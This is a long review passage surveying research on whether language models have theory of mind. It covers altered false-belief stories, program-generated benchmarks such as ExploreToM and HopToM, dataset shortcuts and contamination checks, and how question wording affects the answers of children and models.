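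Telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside the bag did not help it. This counts against the simplest form of the physics explanation, in which Keller and Eisenmann attribute the errors to a language model never having seen a transparent bag. GPT-4 failed to infer that a person who looks at something knows what it is. Pi and colleagues consider that inference arguably part of theory of mind, so the error they explain may still be a failure of theory of mind.

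The 90% result is also less impressive than it looks, because the added words come close to stating what Anna knows. It does show that GPT-4 was not tied to the familiar story's answer. When the text included what Anna had recognised, GPT-4 usually used that information, even though the misleading label remained.

A lack of knowledge about glass can't explain the other failures. For example, a model doesn't need to know anything about glass to work out that Mark remembers where he put the cat.

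### Adults fail some altered stories too

Ullman assumed that his alterations would not trouble anyone with theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, checked this with 757 adults recruited online. They confirmed that GPT models did badly on the altered stories, but the adults also failed on half of the alterations. According to Pi and colleagues, the stories that people found hard included one about a transparent container with a misleading label.

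On ordinary false-belief stories, by contrast, both adults and models were nearly perfect, even on stories that Strachan and colleagues had just written. But their true-belief control was lenient, because a second character moves a different object and the first character's object stays where he left it. A model that always names the place where a character left his object gets both versions right.

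The adults' errors are a problem for the rule that a single failure rules out theory of mind, since that rule would disqualify many people too. But the errors don't show that people and models fail for the same reason. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether either group had stuck to the familiar script or had overlooked the physical facts. Some participants may have read carelessly or found the question ambiguous. When John walks in, he may briefly think the cat is still in the glass chest before he sees that it isn't, and the story doesn't make clear which moment the question is about.

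Sahin and colleagues cite the adults' errors and consider it unsettled whether this kind of fragility distinguishes models from people. To settle it, researchers would have to compare models and people story by story and ask the people who answered wrongly what they had been thinking.

### Caution mistaken for a missing inference

A model can also understand a story but give the wrong answer because it avoids committing to a conclusion. Strachan and colleagues found this in stories about a faux pas, a remark that offends because the speaker doesn't know something. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

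GPT-4 scored well below people on this test, while Meta's LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, scored above them. Almost all the GPT models' wrong answers were that the story did not give enough information. Only two of 349 were that the speaker had known.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- GPT-4 could not infer what the speaker knew.
- It could think of the right explanation but could not choose between that and others.
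- It had the right explanation and considered it the likeliest, but would not commit to it without firm evidence.

To decide between the explanations, Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then got every item right, which fits the third explanation. They suggest that the caution comes from training meant to stop models from making unsupported claims.

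But a model that always answered "she didn't know" would also have got every item right. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark implied that the speaker didn't know, implied that she did, or gave no hint either way. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as people's did. When there was no hint, GPT-4 answered that it was unsure 42 times out of 90, compared with 28 out of 303 for people.

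LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ reliably between the version without a hint and the one that implied knowledge. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those that had none. Its excellent score on the original test probably came from a habit of assuming the speaker didn't know, which happened to match the right answer each time. The model with the weaker score had understood more of the stories. Both findings emerged only when Strachan and colleagues changed what the speaker was likely to know.

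### Which failures have disappeared

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) repeated most of Ullman's alterations on models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini, all from 2025. They wrote a new story for each type of alteration, since Ullman's stories could have been in the models' training data, and graded both the answer and the reasoning behind it. They report results for seven of the eight types, leaving out the question about the person who moved the object.

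Most of the failures with misleading labels had disappeared. With reasoning on, Claude got full marks on the stories with a transparent container, an unreadable label, information from a friend, and a label the character had written herself. The other reasoning models lost a few marks on these, and GPT-5 got one item about an unreadable label completely wrong. All four models got full marks when one character told another that he was going to move the object.

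The models still failed in two cases. Every model scored zero when the object sat on the containers. When it was inside transparent containers, GPT-5 got half marks and the others got zero.

De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard because a reader has to picture the room. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude listed the events correctly, called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Its reasoning did not cover what Adu would see on entering the room. This omission fits de Haan and colleagues' explanation, but it fits just as well with the idea that Claude recognised a familiar pattern and stopped looking for differences.

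The results also match what Pi and colleagues found in GPT-4. In the stories that the newer models solve, the text usually states what the character has been told or has done, while in those they still fail, the reader has to work out what the character can see. The transparent bag is an exception, perhaps because Sam is already looking at the bag when she reads its label. The typical model also did poorly on Tong and colleagues' questions about perception, which points to the same weakness.

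If developers had simply trained their models on Ullman's published alterations, scores on the glass and "on" stories would probably have improved too. But this evidence is limited to two scores for each alteration and model. Newer and stronger models have also come out since, and they may now pass these stories too.

De Haan and colleagues argue that the earlier failures did not show a lack of ability. When they switched Claude's reasoning off, it lost half marks on five of the eight scores for misleading labels. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude first answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, explaining that Jake had put the toys there and knew the label was false. On their view, the model could solve the problem but did not do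 so reliably, and reasoning before answering makes it more reliable. But a question such as "Why?" may also prompt a model to reconsider, and the researchers gave only some of the models this chance to revise their answers.

Other results suggest that reasoning can strengthen a model's tendency to treat characters as mistaken. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores on a reworded version of ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories about moved objects. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason before it answers, got 38.5% and 80.5%. With more reasoning effort, the false-belief score of o3-mini, another reasoning model, rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, while its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. More effort did not have this effect on o1, whose true-belief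 score rose from 37% to 49%.

Another kind of error has disappeared in GPT-5. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a false-belief test with coloured containers. GPT-4o sometimes predicted that a character would search whichever container now stood where the blue one had been, as if people remember where a container was but not which one it was. GPT-5 chose the blue container with a probability of about 100% in every condition.

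### Stories written by a program

Ullman chose not to publish a program for producing more variations because developers could train models on its output. But a model that solves a handful of handwritten stories may still fail on a new one. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) built ExploreToM, a program that writes as many stories as a researcher wants and looks for those that a particular model gets wrong.

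The program builds each story from a small set of actions. A character can enter or leave a room, move an object to another container or room, or change it, for example by salting an apple. Characters can also talk, in private or in front of everyone present. Someone may also watch in secret, or be distracted and miss what happens without the others noticing, which makes the characters' knowledge more uneven.

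Each action is a small piece of code that updates a record of the world and of what each character believes about it. If Beth salts the apple while Anne is out of the room and Charles is in it, the program records that Charles knows about the salt and Anne doesn't. If Diane is watching in secret, the program records that she knows too, and that Beth is unaware that Diane knows. The program can then write questions and work out the answers from this record, without using a language model. A person who checked 100 of these answers agreed with 99.

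Random combinations of actions rarely make a good test. When Sclar and colleagues generated simple stories at random, at least 78% contained nothing on which the characters' beliefs differed, so a model could answer every question by following the facts. They therefore used a search method called A*, which builds a story a few actions at a time and gives each unfinished story *s* a score:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

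Here g(s) is the share of questions about the story so far that the target model answers correctly. The second term, h(s), is a small penalty for stories that seem unlikely to meet the researcher's requirements, such as a certain number of people or rooms. The program estimates this penalty by trying random continuations and counting how many would meet the requirements. It then extends the stories with the lowest scores, mostly those the model is already getting wrong. For each finished story, it could test up to 50 unfinished ones.

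Sclar and colleagues ran the search with 18 combinations of actions. GPT-4o's lowest accuracy on first-order questions was 9%, for stories in which characters move objects between containers and between rooms. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on stories about moved objects that included secret watchers or distracted characters.

### Why 9% is not a pass rate

The two figures are the worst results from a search for failures. GPT-4o scored 77% on another combination, in which characters have private conversations, and Llama's best score was 75%.

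Even a very good model can get a terrible score on items that somebody has chosen because it fails them. Suppose that a model answers 90% of stories correctly, with one question per story. A program that tries 50 stories at random will find at least one that the model gets wrong with a probability of

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995

If the program repeats this process until it has kept a hundred such stories, the model will score close to 0% on them, even though it would still get nine out of ten ordinary stories right. ExploreToM's search also lowers scores, but it is less extreme because each story has several questions and the search has to meet other requirements too.

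The models failed less often on a broader sample of questions. Sclar and colleagues drew 1,000 belief questions at random from the stories the program found for each model, and added second-order questions, which the search had not tried to make hard. GPT-4o got 61% of its own set right and Llama 57%, though guessing may have contributed because some questions need only a yes or a no. GPT-4o did better on the stories chosen to defeat other models, with 68% on Llama's and 74% on those for a third model, Mixtral, as one would expect if part of the difficulty came from the selection. The remaining difficulty carries over between models, so the search found more than one model's chance errors.

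Many of the errors had little to do with beliefs. About half of the questions would have the same answer whichever character they were about, because everyone in the story knows the same thing, so a model only has to keep track of what happened. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions on which the characters' beliefs differed, and the other two models showed the same pattern. A model that loses track of where an object is is also unlikely to work out where a character thinks it is. The low scores on ExploreToM are therefore better evidence that the models of 2024 struggled to follow complicated events than that they misunderstood other minds.

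Results from the program also support Ullman's worry about training. Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on almost 80,000 of ExploreToM's questions and answers, and its score on ToMi, a set of short stories about moved objects, rose from 68% to 95%. Its score stayed below 1% on a test that asks the same kind of question after a long conversation. Sclar and colleagues attribute this to length, because the training stories were much shorter.

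## Memorised stories and questions with shortcuts

The Llama model that improved on ToMi after training on ExploreToM may have learned to work out beliefs in short stories. It may also have learned how such stories usually end. Critics call the second possibility memorisation, but they use that word for three different things, and each would leave different evidence:

- Recalling an item. The model met the story, or a close copy of it, in training and repeats the answer. Evidence would be a copy in the training data, or a model that can continue the story word for word, along with lower scores on new stories of the same kind.
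- Applying a template. The model has read many stories in which someone leaves and an object moves, and it gives a new story the usual ending. It would do well on any story with the familiar plot and worse on equally hard stories with another plot. It would also fail on altered stories like Ullman's.
- Exploiting a regularity of one dataset. The way researchers put a set of questions together can make a simple rule right most of the time. To show that such a rule exists, they can write it as a short program and score it. To show that a model uses it, they need evidence from the model, such as gains on that dataset that don't carry over to others.

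Most checks for contamination, meaning test items or close copies of them in the training data, address only recall.

### Looking for the test items

The simplest precaution is to write new stories, as Trott and colleagues, Kosinski, and Strachan and colleagues all did. A high score on new stories can't come from recall, but the precaution stops working once the stories are published. Keller and Eisenmann think that GPT-4's training data probably included older sets of theory-of-mind tasks, and later models may well have been trained on Kosinski's forty tasks.

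Another approach is to check whether a model can reproduce the test items. *MuSeToM* (2026) describes a test adapted from two older datasets, BigToM and OpenToM. Its developers asked models to produce an example from a named dataset and, given the first sentence of a story, to supply the next. These checks did not flag any of the sampled stories, though the developers accept that they can't completely rule out contamination. A model may have learned from a story without being able to recite it, and it may guess the second sentence of a formulaic story it has never seen. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) deals with both kinds of error in such tests.

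The most direct check for memorisation is to search the training data, but most companies keep theirs secret. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues could search it for Trott and colleagues' 192 passages. In the pretraining data, they skipped sources unlikely to contain the passages, such as code, mathematics, Wikipedia and academic papers. For web text, they looked up the dataset's known addresses and found seven matches, but the crawler had saved those pages without the passages.

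The later training data, which consists of requests and replies, was small enough to search directly. After filtering, about 437,000 examples remained for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3. None contained any of the stories or questions word for word.

Word-for-word recall is therefore an unlikely explanation for OLMo's answers. However, the search would have missed a paraphrase or a copy at another web address. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that blog posts, teaching materials and translations can change the wording of a problem while keeping its structure.

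Kouwenhoven and colleagues' conclusion that the passages are a safe test of general ability seems too strong, because they also note that the passages closely follow the Sally-Anne format. They suggest that the largest OLMo 2 model may have learned the general structure of such stories and be matching new ones to it. To settle this, someone would have to train a model on text without such stories.

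There is some evidence of a template in OLMo 2. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave the same passages to OLMo 2 models at many points in their training. In one variation, the final sentence was about the person who had moved the object. In the John story, that is Anna, who knows the book is in the basket because she put it there. The 13-billion-parameter model, the best of those they tested, still leaned towards the box when John had missed the move.

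GPT-3.5 made the same mistake about Mark and the cat, but nobody outside OpenAI could check its training data. For OLMo 2, a general tendency to treat the character in the question as mistaken is a more likely explanation than recall. Rivière and colleagues also had the model complete sentences about plain facts, such as where the object was at the end of the story and who had put it there. It was generally more accurate on these than on beliefs, so its mistakes were not simply a failure to follow the story.

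### The Sally-Anne plot and random stories

If a model relies on a template, it should do better on the familiar plot than on an unfamiliar one of the same length. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, made this comparison with StorySim, a program that writes stories to a specification:

D = (C, φ, G, E, n)

Here C is the set of characters, φ is the kind of action they perform, G is a map of the places and the routes between them, E is the list of events the researcher fixes in advance, and n is the total number of events. The program fills in everything else at random, consistent with the fixed events.

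In a typical story, Bob is in a room with Alice and sees her leave for a second room. Later, Alice goes to a third room while Bob is elsewhere. The question is where Bob thinks Alice is, and the correct answer is the second room. According to the model's instructions, people in the same place can see where someone goes when they leave, and people in different places can't see each other.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 both scored 100% on the exact Sally-Anne plot, told in five events. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%.

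A model relying on a memorised template would show this drop, but the random stories differ in more than familiarity. They are about where a person is rather than where an object is, and the model has to apply a rule about who can see whom. That extra work could account for some of the drop. Both models also still scored far above what they could get by guessing among several rooms, so neither depended entirely on the familiar plot.

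Recall can't explain the scores on the random stories, because a program made up their long series of random moves just before the test. Getachew and Saparov also searched C4, a large collection of web text, and found no matching sequence of five words, but that adds little evidence because sentences such as "Charlie enters room_3" are rare on the web anyway. Twelve students with no prior knowledge of the task answered 50 questions each and averaged 96%, so the stories aren't hard for people.

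A model may fail a long story because it can't follow the events, so Getachew and Saparov wrote control questions that don't mention beliefs. They used 100 stories of 100 events each and asked about the same moment in three ways:

- The belief question was of the form "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?"
- The question about people asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her.
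- For the question about objects, the characters became things that someone outside the story moves around, and the model had to say where one of them was moved to.

All three questions have the same answer. The controls specify which moment to look for, but the model has to work that out for the belief question. Every model did worse on the belief question, including GPT-5.4, which beat the much older GPT-4 by only 9 percentage points. The GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored almost the same on the control about people as on the one about objects. DeepSeek's V4 Flash did much better on the one about objects.

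Getachew and Saparov infer that a model's ability to follow events limits how well it can answer questions about beliefs. The Qwen results fit this, as those models never answered a belief question correctly after failing its control question. The GPT-5.4 results fit less well, because the model got 19 control questions about people wrong but answered the belief question correctly for 10 of those stories.

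They also added characters, because a model is unlikely to have read many false-belief stories with a large cast. The number of characters made almost no difference to GPT-4's and R1's answers about beliefs, which is evidence against the models relying on a template that only works for two or three people. But the stories stayed at 100 events, so a larger cast meant fewer moves for each person, which may have made the important ones easier to find. GPT-4 got better at the control questions as the cast grew.

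The wrong answers don't suggest that the models were retelling the Sally and Anne story. GPT-4 most often replied that it didn't have enough information, and R1 often ran out of space while reasoning. When the models named a wrong room, they most often chose the first one where the two characters had met. OpenAI's o3-mini made this mistake the most, and it was the best model on first-order questions but the worst on second-order ones.

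### Rules that answer a whole dataset

Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel released ToMi in 2019, partly to prevent shortcuts. Programs trained on an earlier set of stories, ToM-bAbI, had picked up accidental patterns in it, so ToMi varies the order of the sentences and adds irrelevant characters and remarks. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) argues that ToMi is still prone to the same problem. It has only six kinds of sentence, such as someone entering a room or moving an object, in a limited number of orders. The program that generates the stories fills in names, objects and places at random.

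The random nouns can change what a sensible reader would answer. In one story, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. In ToMi, the correct answer is always that Ethan thinks the object is in the basket. In a small study, 80% of people agreed when the object was a hat and the other container was a box. Only 20% agreed when they were an apple and a pantry, presumably because a pantry is usually in or near a kitchen, where Ethan now is. On the pantry version, a model that had learned ToMi's pattern would score higher than one that thought about pantries as people do.

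Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, searched eight datasets for shortcuts. They showed a language model some of the questions and answers, asked it to suggest simple rules, and turned each rule into a program that learns nothing. They then ran the program on questions that had played no part in the search. A rule h counted as a shortcut if

A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.20

where A(h) is the rule's accuracy and A₀ is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted which option was correct.

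Four of the eight datasets had shortcuts. One was FANToM, a set of conversations with questions. In its two-option questions about facts, any option containing "does not provide" was always wrong. The other three, ToMi, ExploreToM and Hi-ToM, consist of stories. Hi-ToM is a 2023 dataset with questions up to the fourth order.

| Dataset | Rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | If the question includes "really" or "now", name the last container; if it includes "beginning", name the first | 75% |
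| ExploreToM | For rooms, name the only or most prominent room; for containers, name the last one mentioned, or the first if the question is about the beginning | 91% |
| Hi-ToM | Name the place where the object was when the outermost character in the question left | 95% |

The ToMi rules cover questions about where an object really is and where it was at the start, which were not meant to test beliefs. A model can therefore answer the belief questions poorly and still have a high average, so a ToMi score means little unless researchers report results for the belief questions separately.

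A shortcut's existence also doesn't show that a model uses it. On the four datasets with shortcuts, the shortcut rules scored more than 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o can't have been following them consistently. Its low scores on ExploreToM were real failures. A future high score on the same questions would be hard to interpret, particularly if the model had been trained on similar ones.

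Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found the clearest sign of a trained model using a shortcut. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on first-, second- and third-order Hi-ToM questions, rewarding correct answers. Its scores then rose with the order of the question, from 73.3% on first-order questions to 77.5% on second-order, 86.7% on third-order and 94.2% on fourth-order, even though it had not practised fourth-order questions. Before training, with written reasoning, it had scored 65.8% on first-order questions and 34.2% on fourth-order ones.

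Someone who works through one belief after another should find a question with four beliefs harder than a question with one. A model that uses the Hi-ToM rule would not find it harder, because the rule is right 99% of the time on third- and fourth-order questions. The trained model scored 59.9% on OpenToM, which was not part of the training, compared with 59.2% before training.

Training on a dataset with shortcuts can even lower a model's score on another test. When Zhong and colleagues trained a model of the same size on ExploreToM, its ExploreToM score rose from 62% to between 94% and 96%, depending on the method, but its Hi-ToM score fell from 43.6% to about 35%.

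Sarangi and Salam conclude that small models struggle to acquire a general theory of mind through this kind of training, whereas Zhong and colleagues blame the datasets. They trained a model on first-order questions from OpenToM, where they had found no shortcuts, and its score on second-order questions rose from 45.7% to 74.3%. This suggests that a model trained on better data can apply what it learns to a kind of question it wasn't trained on. But both sets of questions come from OpenToM, so the model could have relied on a regularity that the researchers missed.

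### Four nested beliefs settled by one event

Even a question about several nested beliefs can sometimes be answered with a simple rule. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people see the cake's last move and know that the others saw it, that single event settles every belief in the question, and a reader can name the cake's real location without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

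The researchers therefore define an effective order. They break a question with k nested beliefs into successively longer parts: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each part j, they find the latest event in the story that settles it, and call that event s_j. The effective order is the number of different events:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}| ≤ k

Suppose the cake starts in a tin while all four people are in the kitchen. It then moves to the fridge, the cupboard and finally the oven. In one version, everybody stays and watches. In another, Dan leaves before the first move, Carol before the second and Ben before the third, and those who remain see each of them go.

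| Part of the question | Event that settles it if everyone stays | Event that settles it if they leave one by one |
|---|---|---|
| What Amy thinks | Move to the oven | Move to the oven |
| What Amy thinks Ben thinks | Move to the oven | Move to the cupboard |
| What Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | Move to the oven | Move to the fridge |
| What Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks | Move to the oven | Cake in the tin at the start |
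| Effective order | r = 1 | r = 4 |

The question is the same in both versions, but the answer is the oven in one and the tin in the other. The question has full effective order when r equals k, as in the second version.

A question can still have a shortcut even at full order. Dan himself also thinks the cake is in the tin, so a reader who ignores Amy, Ben and Carol will still be right. A writer could block this shortcut by having Dan secretly watch the last move through a window. He would then know that the cake is in the oven, but the answer to the full question would still be the tin.

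You and colleagues calculated the effective order of questions at the highest level of three datasets.

| Dataset | Questions | Nested beliefs | Average effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions had full effective order. In just over half of the cases where a belief added nothing, the extra person had learned where the object was from the same event as someone already in the question. In a third of these cases, people had seen different parts of the story, but the object had not moved in between. In the rest, a single statement by a character or the narrator determined several beliefs at once.

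A model could also answer many questions correctly without tracking every belief. For 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the correct answer matched either the object's real final location or the answer to a question with fewer nested beliefs. The dataset also contains errors. It includes each question twice, with different instructions, and for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions, the two copies list different answers as correct.

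The problem also occurs in MoToMQA, a handwritten test with levels up to six. Other researchers had reported that language models match adults on this test. None of its statements above level three had full effective order, although a language model did the annotation for this part of the audit.

Effective order describes the story and the question, so it can't show for certain how a reader reaches the answer. Someone could work through all four beliefs even when one event determines them. A question with r = 1 may be a fair test of whether a reader understands that everyone knows the same thing, but a correct answer is poor evidence that a model can keep track of four different perspectives.

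### HopToM

To test that ability, You and colleagues built a benchmark called HopToM. They decided who would see or hear what before writing any text, then checked that each main question had full effective order. They designed 10 basic situations, which include secret observers, lies, misunderstandings and people who are present but not paying attention. Each situation has 10 variants with different names, objects and settings, and each variant appears once as prose and once as dialogue. Each of the 200 texts has five main questions, from first to fifth order, and four control questions that simpler reasoning can answer.

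They gave the 1,000 main questions to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in September 2026, without extended reasoning. The models had to write their own answers.

| Belief order | Average accuracy | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| First | 73.5% | 92.0% |
| Second | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| Third | 43.6% | 58.5% |
| Fourth | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Fifth | 21.9% | 36.0% |

The models missed about a quarter of the first-order questions, so nesting doesn't account for all of the difficulty. The situations are complicated, and the format matters too, since Claude Opus 5.5 did far better when it could choose from a list of answers. The 200 questions at each order draw on only 10 basic situations, so they are less varied than you might expect from a set that size.

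The slight rise at the fifth order may come from a regularity in HopToM. In the main questions, each added belief depends on an earlier event, so the answer to a fifth-order question tends to be one of the object's first locations. A model that simply names an early location will sometimes be right.

Two smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, clearly benefited from shortcuts. On some of the main questions above the first order, the correct answer matched the object's real place, one character's own belief or the answer to a shorter question. Gemma got 64% of these right and Qwen 56%, but both got only about 10% right when there was no such match. At the fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and half of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question, which suggests that the models often ignored some of the beliefs in the question.

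Reasoning improved scores a great deal. When You and colleagues asked the four larger models to reason step by step, they averaged 39.3% on fourth-order questions about the prose stories. With extended reasoning, they averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order ones. The scores without reasoning are therefore a poor guide to how well these models can do when they reason.

You and colleagues also had each model write down who had seen or heard what, then used a short program to work out the nested beliefs from those notes. When the models used extended reasoning to write the notes, the scores rose to 83.2% and 85.8%. On a sample of 90 questions, the program got every answer right when the notes were correct, so the remaining errors in that sample came from the notes.

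People found the questions hard too. Twenty adults recruited online in China each read three of the stories and answered all nine questions about each, without being able to look back at the text. They got 33.3% of the main questions right overall, with scores of 58.3% at the first order and only 6.7% at the fourth. They got 41.7% of the fourth-order controls right, so like the smaller models, they did much better when simpler reasoning was enough.

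The study was small, with only three stories, and the models had the whole text available while they answered, so it can't show that models are better than people at nested beliefs. The participants had trouble with even the first-order questions, which suggests that memory caused much of their difficulty. Still, a model's failure on the fourth-order questions is weak evidence that it lacks theory of mind, as is failure on the altered stories that adults also failed.

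## How the wording of the question changes the answer

A test-taker can understand a story and still give the wrong answer because they interpret the question differently from how the tester meant it. In an early demonstration in 1991, the psychologists Siegal and Beattie found that many more 3-year-olds answered correctly when asked where a character would look *first* for a lost pet than when asked where she would look.

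### One added word

In *Competence and performance in belief-desire reasoning across two cultures*, Yazdi, German and colleagues (2006) repeated the experiment with 194 children in Iran. In one of their stories, Maryam wants to find her kitten. She thinks it is in the kitchen, but it is really in the bathroom. The experimenter tells the child all of this, so the child only has to work out what Maryam will do. The table shows how many children answered correctly for both of two such stories.

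| Children | "Where will she look?" | "Where will she look first?" |
|---|---|---|
| Siegal and Beattie, 3-year-olds | 20% | 60% |
| Siegal and Beattie, 4-year-olds | 30% | 65% |
| Iran, 3-year-olds | 9% | 37% |
| Iran, 4-year-olds | 43% | 75% |

Siegal and Beattie's explanation is that 3-year-olds have less practice than adults at working out why someone is asking a question. An adult who hears "Where will Maryam look?" realises that the experimenter has just mentioned her mistake for a reason and wants to know how it will mislead her. A 3-year-old may think the question is about where Maryam should look to find her kitten, and the bathroom is a sensible answer to that. The word "first" makes this reading less likely because it directs the child to the start of a search that may not succeed straight away. Bloom and German include this confusion between "will" and "should" among the task's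 extra demands.

Adding "first" may instead help children only by hinting that the answer is the place where the pet isn't. If so, it should make them fail when the character's belief is true. Siegal and Beattie checked this with groups of 12 children. Adding "first" raised the share who got the false-belief story right from 42% to 83%, while the share who got the true-belief story right fell from 92% to 83%. In the Iranian version, the true-belief figure fell from 13 out of 13 children to 7 out of 9. Both declines are in the direction a hint would produce, but the groups are too small to tell whether they are due to chance.

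A third experiment, with British preschoolers, dealt with the problem better. Yazdi and colleagues first gave the children a true-belief story and kept only those who correctly answered both where Sally thought her marble was and where she would look first. So these children didn't take "first" as a signal to pick the empty place. On the false-belief story, 14% of the youngest group, aged about three and a quarter, answered the "think" question correctly, and 55% the "look first" question. Ten children passed only the "look first" question, and none passed only the "think" question.

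Yazdi and colleagues also suggest how the clarification might work. People usually assume that others' beliefs are true, so a child has to suppress that assumption to predict a mistake. The word "first" draws attention to the place Sally has in mind, which leaves the child less to suppress. On either account, 3-year-olds have some grasp of false belief that the standard question doesn't detect.

They also note that children generally do about as well when asked where a character *thinks* an object is as when asked where she will *look* for it. For language models, the choice of verb matters a great deal.

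### Two endings for the same story

Trott and colleagues wrote the 192 versions of their 12 stories to measure the effect of such details separately. The last sentence uses a verb of thinking in half of the versions ("John thinks the book is in the") and a verb of action in the other half ("John goes to get the book from the").

Their score for the John story, log p(box) − log p(basket), is a logarithm, so adding to it multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities. With GPT-3, changing "goes to get" to "thinks" added an average of 2.93, and

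e^2.93 ≈ 19

If GPT-3 gave the box and the basket equal probability after "goes to get the book from the", the average shift would make the box about 19 times as likely as the basket after "thinks the book is in the".

A shift like this can improve one score and ruin another without changing how well the model keeps track of what John knows. Imagine a model whose score is always 2 points lower when John has watched the move, and always 2.9 points higher after "thinks":

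| | "John goes to get the book from the" | "John thinks the book is in the" |
|---|---|---|
| John missed the move | −0.5: basket (wrong) | 2.4: box (right) |
| John watched the move | −2.5: basket (right) | 0.4: box (wrong) |

This imaginary model is right only half the time, which is chance level, even though what John saw changes its score by the same amount in both columns. A researcher who tested it only on false-belief stories ending in "thinks" would give it a perfect score.

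The order in which the story mentioned the places also affected GPT-3's score. The score was 1.32 higher when the original place came first, which makes that place nearly four times as likely relative to the other. Trott and colleagues' design cancels this out, but an ordinary Sally-Anne story mentions the original place first, which may help a model give the false-belief answer.

### Forty-one open models

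OpenAI has since withdrawn the version of GPT-3 that Trott and colleagues used. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from five families, including Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2.

For 14 of the 41 models, the score depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The best models, all 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, scored 74.5%. GPT-3 scored the same, and attentive adults scored 82.7% on these passages. A model with ten times as many parameters tended to score about 8 percentage points higher.

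The count of 14 partly reflects how many small models were in the sample. In a supplementary test of seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, the character's knowledge affected every model's score, but the models' accuracy was still only 57.8% to 73.4%.

The 2026 study also compared models with people passage by passage. For all 41 models, knowing whether the character saw the move helped predict people's answers even after accounting for the model's scores, so no model's scores captured everything that guides those answers. The closest model's scores accounted for only 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages.

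Both people and models were more inclined towards the original place when the question used "thinks". The verb made people's odds of naming that place about 2.8 times as high, an effect near the middle of the range for the models. What the character had seen affected people's answers far more than any model's. Trott and colleagues therefore conclude that patterns in language could in principle produce the human reaction to "thinks", but not human sensitivity to what others know.

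The second half of that conclusion has stronger evidence than the first. The models' reactions to "thinks" ranged from a strong pull towards the original place to a slight pull away from it, so the human figure could easily have fallen somewhere in the middle. The effect also grew with model size, so a sample with more large models would have had a different middle.

An unfinished sentence might be an unfair test for models trained to answer questions, so Trott and colleagues also tested the 21 instruction-tuned models with questions about the stories. Average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve. In the example they give, though, the new format keeps the verb "think" from the unfinished sentence. The question is "Where does David think the wine is?", and the model's answer begins "David thinks the wine is in the".

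### Better on false beliefs, worse on true ones

Across the 17 models Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, "thinks" raised accuracy when the character's belief was false and lowered it when the belief was true. "Goes to get" had the opposite effect.

Their results for OLMo 2 at the end of its main stage of training show how large the effect can be. Each percentage in the table comes from 48 passages. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many percentage points more often the model named the original place when the character had missed the move than when the character had watched it. A model that ignored what the character knew would score 0, and a perfect one would score 100.

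| OLMo 2 model | Last sentence | False belief correct | True belief correct | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | goes to get | 4% | 100% | 4 |
| 7 billion parameters | thinks | 56% | 69% | 25 |
| 13 billion parameters | goes to get | 54% | 90% | 44 |
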